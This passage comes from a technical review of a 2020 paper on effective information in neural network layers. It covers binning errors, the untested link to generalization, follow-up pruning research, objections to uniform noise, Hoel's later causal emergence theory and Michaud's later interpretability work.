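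To calculate the error roughly, suppose a sigmoid neuron has 25 inputs with weights of about 1 and −1, which cancel on average. Its output has about 3 bits of entropy, but the binned inputs account for only about 2.3, so the estimate is about 0.7 bits too high. With weights of 0.1 and −0.1, it is only about 0.1 bits too high. The overestimate therefore grows as training enlarges the weights. For six neurons with unrelated weights, it would grow by about 3 bits.

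All of the error carries over into feedforward integrated information, because the small histograms used to compute EI_parts don't have this problem. Since the Iris layers have enough samples to avoid it too, the error favors the reported result and could account for a good part of that result. The finding would be safer if it also held for just the MNIST layers with six inputs.

Marrow and colleagues warn that wider layers may need many more samples, and that EI is in general much harder to compute than EI_parts. But they write that 10 million samples were enough for their networks, citing tests that went up to only six neurons. In those tests, EI first rises as samples accumulate, then falls and levels off. With 25 inputs, the estimate would level off before the fall, once the output entropy settled, and would start to fall only when input combinations began to repeat, which takes hundreds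 of billions of samples. The estimate would therefore pass a check for levelling off while it was still wrong.

A more efficient way to get the correct value would be to pick 1,000 input combinations at random, draw 10,000 exact inputs from within each, and measure how much the output bins vary. The average entropy of the outputs within a combination is the amount to subtract from H(outputs). This uses the same number of samples, 10 million.

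### From the measures to generalization

None of the experiments directly tests the link to generalization. Marrow and colleagues used networks that differ in task, depth and activation function, but they didn't check whether the measures distinguish networks that generalize well from those that generalize poorly.

The overfitting period is the closest the experiments come to testing whether effective information (EI) helps explain generalization. If EI really is flat during that period, it doesn't track the change in generalization. The drift towards degeneracy on the video page might track it better, but the group gives no numbers for that drift.

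Swapping labels in the test set ruins accuracy without changing the network. The measures can also stay the same when the network itself changes. Swapping the output neurons for 3 and 4 in a trained MNIST network, along with their incoming weights, makes it misclassify nearly every 3 as a 4 and vice versa. EI, sensitivity, degeneracy, EI_parts and feedforward integrated information all stay exactly the same, because none of them depends on the order of the outputs. Shifting all five output neurons by one place would reduce a network's accuracy from 95% to 5% or less without changing any layer's position in the causal plane.

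The measures alone therefore can't determine how well a network generalizes. The causal structure does change in this example, since different pixels now drive the neuron that stands for "3", but the measures don't take into account which output is which. They might still predict generalization among the networks that training produces, since training may never produce the scrambled one, but establishing that correlation would require evidence from many trained networks.

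Marrow and colleagues offer the link to generalization as a hypothesis, writing that differences between layers "may assist generalizability". In the notes for deep-ei version 0.7.0, released on 28 October 2020, two days after the preprint, they list what EI can reveal about generalization among the questions they had not looked into. They also propose a good test, training some networks normally and others on randomly shuffled labels. Shuffled labels have no rule to learn, so a network can fit them only by memorizing. If the two groups took different paths through the causal plane, the measures would at least distinguish memorizing from generalizing.

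The test would need a different setup from the paper's, because a network with 252 weights can't memorize random labels for 30,000 images. It might memorize them for a few dozen. Using a much larger network instead would make the undersampling worse.

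## How was the paper received, and how does it relate to Michaud's later work?

*Entropy*'s editors singled the paper out, but searches under both Marrow's and Mattsson's names turn up only one paper that builds directly on it, though a citation index might list more. The follow-up's goal was to make networks smaller. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of research on causal emergence, includes the 2020 paper among more than 100 references.

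### Choosing which neurons to remove

In *On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning*, Ferianc, Sankaran and colleagues (2021) name the 2020 paper as the main inspiration for their work on pruning, which means deleting neurons from a trained network to save computing time and memory. Most pruning methods rank neurons by a rule of thumb, such as the size of their weights. Ferianc, Sankaran and colleagues rank them by how much information they transmit when noise runs through the network. They also repeat the 2020 paper's argument that generalization must depend on causal structure.

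Ferianc and colleagues' program feeds 5,000 random inputs into the network and records every neuron's activation. For each connection, it sorts the two neurons' activations into 32 bins each and computes the mutual information between them. It scores each neuron by adding up the mutual information of its incoming connections, then removes the neurons with the lowest scores. This score is closer to EI_parts than to effective information (EI), and takes much less computation. They also changed the noise, which enters only at the network's input and then passes through the layers. It follows a bell curve, which they consider closer to real data than a uniform distribution.

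They trained 12 small networks on CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of objects) and 12 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The networks had one to three hidden layers of 16 to 256 neurons. Their method generally increased the error rate less than five other methods did, including random removal, especially when it removed few neurons. They call the improvements "marginal".

This is some evidence that information under noise identifies neurons that matter for performance on new images. But the scores for the first hidden layer are questionable. Each neuron there has 3,072 inputs, one for each color value in a 32 × 32 image. Because the inputs are independent, a neuron's true information values can add up to at most log₂ 32, or 5 bits. However, 5,000 samples spread over a 32 × 32 histogram also produce chance patterns that look like information. By a rough estimate, these add several hundredths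 of a bit per connection, or more than 100 bits per neuron. The ranking in that layer may therefore depend mostly on how widely each neuron's output spreads over the bins.

Ferianc and colleagues also checked whether their scores follow the size of the weights, which is a concern for EI too. They conclude that the connection is relatively weak, but in the first layer of their largest CIFAR-10 network, the correlation between the rankings by score and by weight size was 0.86. For the second layer, they report a Spearman correlation of 0.5 and a Kendall correlation of −0.15. These look incompatible, since Spearman's is normally at most about 0.28 when Kendall's is −0.15.

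The method did poorly on MNIST, the data set that Marrow and colleagues used, and on a similar set of clothing images. Ferianc and colleagues blame the noise, because most pixels in these images are zero and so their values look nothing like random values from a bell curve. The method also got worse as networks got deeper. Noise that has passed through several layers makes the inputs to later layers more realistic, but it no longer reaches each neuron independently. This brings back the confusion between cause and correlation that independent noise removes.

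### Similar measures in other work

Other researchers have followed related measures through training. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict the next step of a ten-dimensional signal generated by a simple three-dimensional system. They then tested the networks on systems that were not in the training data. Their measure, Ψ, has the same whole-minus-parts form as feedforward integrated information:

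Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Yₜⁱ; Vₜ₊₁),

where V is a three-number summary of the network's internal state and Yⁱ is the activation of neuron i. Ψ first fell and then rose during training, while the prediction error fell steadily. Rajpal and Goodman report that its size reliably predicts how well a network generalizes.

Marrow and colleagues never made that comparison across trained networks. But the comparison doesn't vindicate EI, because Ψ is calculated from the network's ordinary activity, without intervention. Like feedforward integrated information, Ψ can also rise just because neurons become less alike.

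Two other papers address technical problems that the 2020 measures share. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) treats a network's output as the center of a bell curve whose width is the network's typical error. This keeps EI finite without bins. Dividing EI by the number of input dimensions then makes networks of different sizes easier to compare. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) splits EI into the effects of single variables and the effects that variables have only in combination. It relies on independent inputs to remove redundancy among causes, much as feedforward integrated information does for a layer with one output.

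These resemblances don't show that the 2020 paper influenced any of the three.

### Is uniform noise the right choice?

Most published criticism of EI concerns causal emergence, which Marrow and colleagues don't use. But the objection that the uniform distribution of inputs is an arbitrary choice also applies to their work.

In 2017, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a distribution that is uniform in a detailed description of a system is usually not uniform in a coarser one, as Hoel recounts in *a primer on causal emergence*. If you used the same interventions in both descriptions, the coarser one would no longer have higher effective information (EI).

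A neural network has a version of this problem even at a single level of description. In a chain of three ReLU neurons with 8 bins each, where both connections have a weight of 1, each connection has an EI of 3 bits. Changing the weights to 2 and 0.5 lowers the EI of each connection to 2 bits, but the network's output stays the same for every input because the second weight undoes the first. With weights of 8 and 1/8, the output is still the same, but both EI values are 0. All three networks therefore generalize identically. Their EI differs because the experimenter draws the noise from a fixed range and counts outputs in a fixed range, regardless of the range the middle neuron uses.

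Uniform noise can also miss the states a layer enters in use. Suppose training pushes six sigmoid neurons close to their limits, so that on real images each one is below 0.1 or above 0.9. Uniform noise puts all six in those ranges only about once in 15,600 samples. EI is then based almost entirely on how the next layer responds to patterns it never receives from real images.

Hoel mainly defends uniform noise by comparing it to a randomized trial run by someone with no prior knowledge of the effects. The noise covers every state and injects as much information as possible. Hoel also argues that Aaronson's alternative, using the same interventions at every scale, leads to absurd results, such as having to count the atoms in a light switch before you could say how strongly it controls the bulb.

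That answer is reasonable for comparing scales, but it doesn't address the chain of ReLU neurons, where only the units of the middle neuron change. The comparison with a randomized trial also gives no reason to prefer uniform noise over other random noise. Hoel accepts a related criticism in the same essay, writing that nobody has proved that EI is the unique or best measure of causation and that there "could indeed be superior measures".

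Eberhardt and Lee (2022) develop the objection further in *Causal Emergence*. They criticize Hoel's 2016 account for its averaging steps and for its use of a maximum-entropy distribution, which they describe in their abstract as "extraneous to the system under investigation". The averaging makes interventions ambiguous. For example, "raise total cholesterol" could mean raising either of two kinds of cholesterol that have different effects on the heart.

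Bins create a similar ambiguity in a network. Setting a neuron to its third bin could mean setting it to any of many exact activations, which may have different effects on the next layer. The EI calculation resolves this by averaging over them uniformly.

Eberhardt and Lee also show that in Hoel's framework, grouping states and then following the system over several steps can give a different answer from following the system first and then grouping. The ReLU chain with weights of 8 and 1/8 has the same problem. If you bin the values after each connection, no information seems to get through, but if you run the whole chain before binning, all 3 bits do. So you can't use layer-by-layer EI values to determine how much information a whole network transmits.

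One of the journal's reviewers of Eberhardt and Lee called uniform inputs arbitrary, but saw nothing wrong with them for studying a mechanism itself rather than a system's actual activity. That seems right, and it fits the 2020 paper's stated aim of describing causal structure. This defense of uniform inputs is less helpful for studying generalization, which also depends on the data.

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst makes a different criticism in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020). Dewhurst argues that EI can show which description of a system gives better causal explanations, but not that the coarser description has causal powers of its own, because any intervention on a large-scale state also changes the small-scale parts that make it up. A revised version appeared in 2021 as *Causal emergence from effective information: Neither causal nor emergent?* Dewhurst doesn't object to uniform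 noise, and the argument has little force against Marrow, Michaud and Hoel's paper, which measures neurons directly and claims no new causal powers for groups of them.

### What Hoel has kept and changed

Hoel has since become more flexible about the choice of interventions. *Consilience in Causation* (2025), which Hoel co-wrote, compares more than a dozen measures of causation and considers three distributions for each.

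The first is the distribution of states that the system reaches by itself. This can hide causes. For example, if gates in a ring copy one another and all hold the same value, nothing varies, so there seems to be no causation. The second is the uniform distribution, which gives weight to far-fetched alternatives. If a friend forgets to water your plant and it dies, the Queen of England's failure to water it also counts as a cause. Hoel and his co-author still defend uniform interventions where a model already contains only relevant parts, and they give connected neurons as an example.

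The third option, which they use for their main results, is to sample only states close to the actual one. They place *Causal Geometry* (2020), which extends EI to continuous systems, among the earlier approaches that do this. In an image classifier, sampling this way could mean adding a little noise to the activations that real images produce. It would keep the measurement close to normal use, but the results would again depend on the data set, which Marrow, Michaud and Hoel wanted to avoid.

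They found causal emergence under all three choices of distribution. An earlier preprint of the study, *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), reports one exception. A system's overall EI showed no causal emergence when the interventions followed the system's own distribution, so the choice of distribution matters particularly for EI.

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, goes further and stops relying on EI. For a system with n states, EI splits into

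EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n.

Determinism and degeneracy each run from 0 to 1. The new theory keeps both and drops the size term, log₂ n. A light switch has an EI of 1 bit and a 256-position dial has an EI of 8 bits, but both score 1 under the new theory. Hoel still recommends uniform interventions, but no longer needs them to detect causal emergence.

Applying this change to the 2020 paper's networks would solve only part of the problem with bins. A ReLU connection with a weight of 1 would score 1 for any number of bins. With a weight of 0.5, it would score 0.67 with 8 bins, 0.75 with 16 and 0.83 with 64, so the result would still depend on how many bins the experimenter chose.

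Degeneracy also means something different in the two works. In Hoel's newer theory, it is zero when every cause has its own effect, so a layer that copies one input to two outputs has no degeneracy. The 2020 formula gives the same layer 1 bit. Unlike the 2020 formula, the newer definition doesn't use sensitivity and can't give a negative value.

Hoel demonstrates the new theory on Markov chains, systems that move between states with fixed probabilities. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend it to show how causation spreads over all of a system's scales. Both papers develop the theory behind EI, but neither presents a new version of the method for neural network layers.

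### Michaud's later research

On a personal website, Michaud describes the work with Hoel as undergraduate research "on deep learning theory". Michaud's CV lists a Berkeley degree from 2017 to 2021 and a physics doctorate at MIT from 2021 to 2025, supervised by Max Tegmark. On the website, Michaud says the doctoral thesis, *Decomposing Deep Neural Network Minds into Parts*, aims to understand the mechanisms inside networks and how and why networks learn them.

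That is close to the aim of the 2020 paper, and the continuity of interest is clear, but neither the website nor the CV connects the two or documents an influence of EI on the later research. Both list the paper among Michaud's publications, though the website leaves it out of a shorter list of selected works.

The work that Michaud calls "most recognizable" is *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), written with Ziming Liu, Uzay Girit and Tegmark. It tries to explain why a network's loss falls in a regular way as the network or its training data grows. The hypothesis is that networks learn many separate skills, called quanta, starting with the ones needed most often. If how often the k-th skill is needed is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), the loss that remains after n skills is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. With α = 0.5, for example, learning 100 times as many skills cuts the remaining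 loss to a tenth. The loss looks smooth even though each skill may appear suddenly, because it averages over thousands of them.

Both papers are attempts to relate the loss to what changes inside a network. Marrow and colleagues summarize each layer in a few numbers, averaged over random inputs, while the later model divides what the network has learned into parts that matter for particular inputs. EI could easily miss such a part. If it matters for only one real input in a thousand, uniform noise may never produce an input that uses it.

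Michaud also co-wrote two papers on grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after fitting its training data. Grokking would be a much better setting for testing EI than the 2020 experiments, because generalization improves sharply while the training loss barely changes.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Can Rager, Michaud and three others, is the later work whose method is most like the 2020 paper's. It also uses interventions inside networks to find out what causes what, but the networks are language models and the interventions act on "features", patterns of activation that a second network has learned to pick out and that people can often interpret. The researchers give the model real sentences, change a feature's value, and estimate how much this changes a particular output, such as the choice between a singular and a plural verb.

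Because they choose the output in advance, their results, unlike EI, depend on what each output means. They also link their interventions to generalization more directly. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. The classifier relied partly on gender, so it did poorly on new biographies where gender and profession weren't linked. After they identified and switched off the features related to gender, it did much better on the new biographies.
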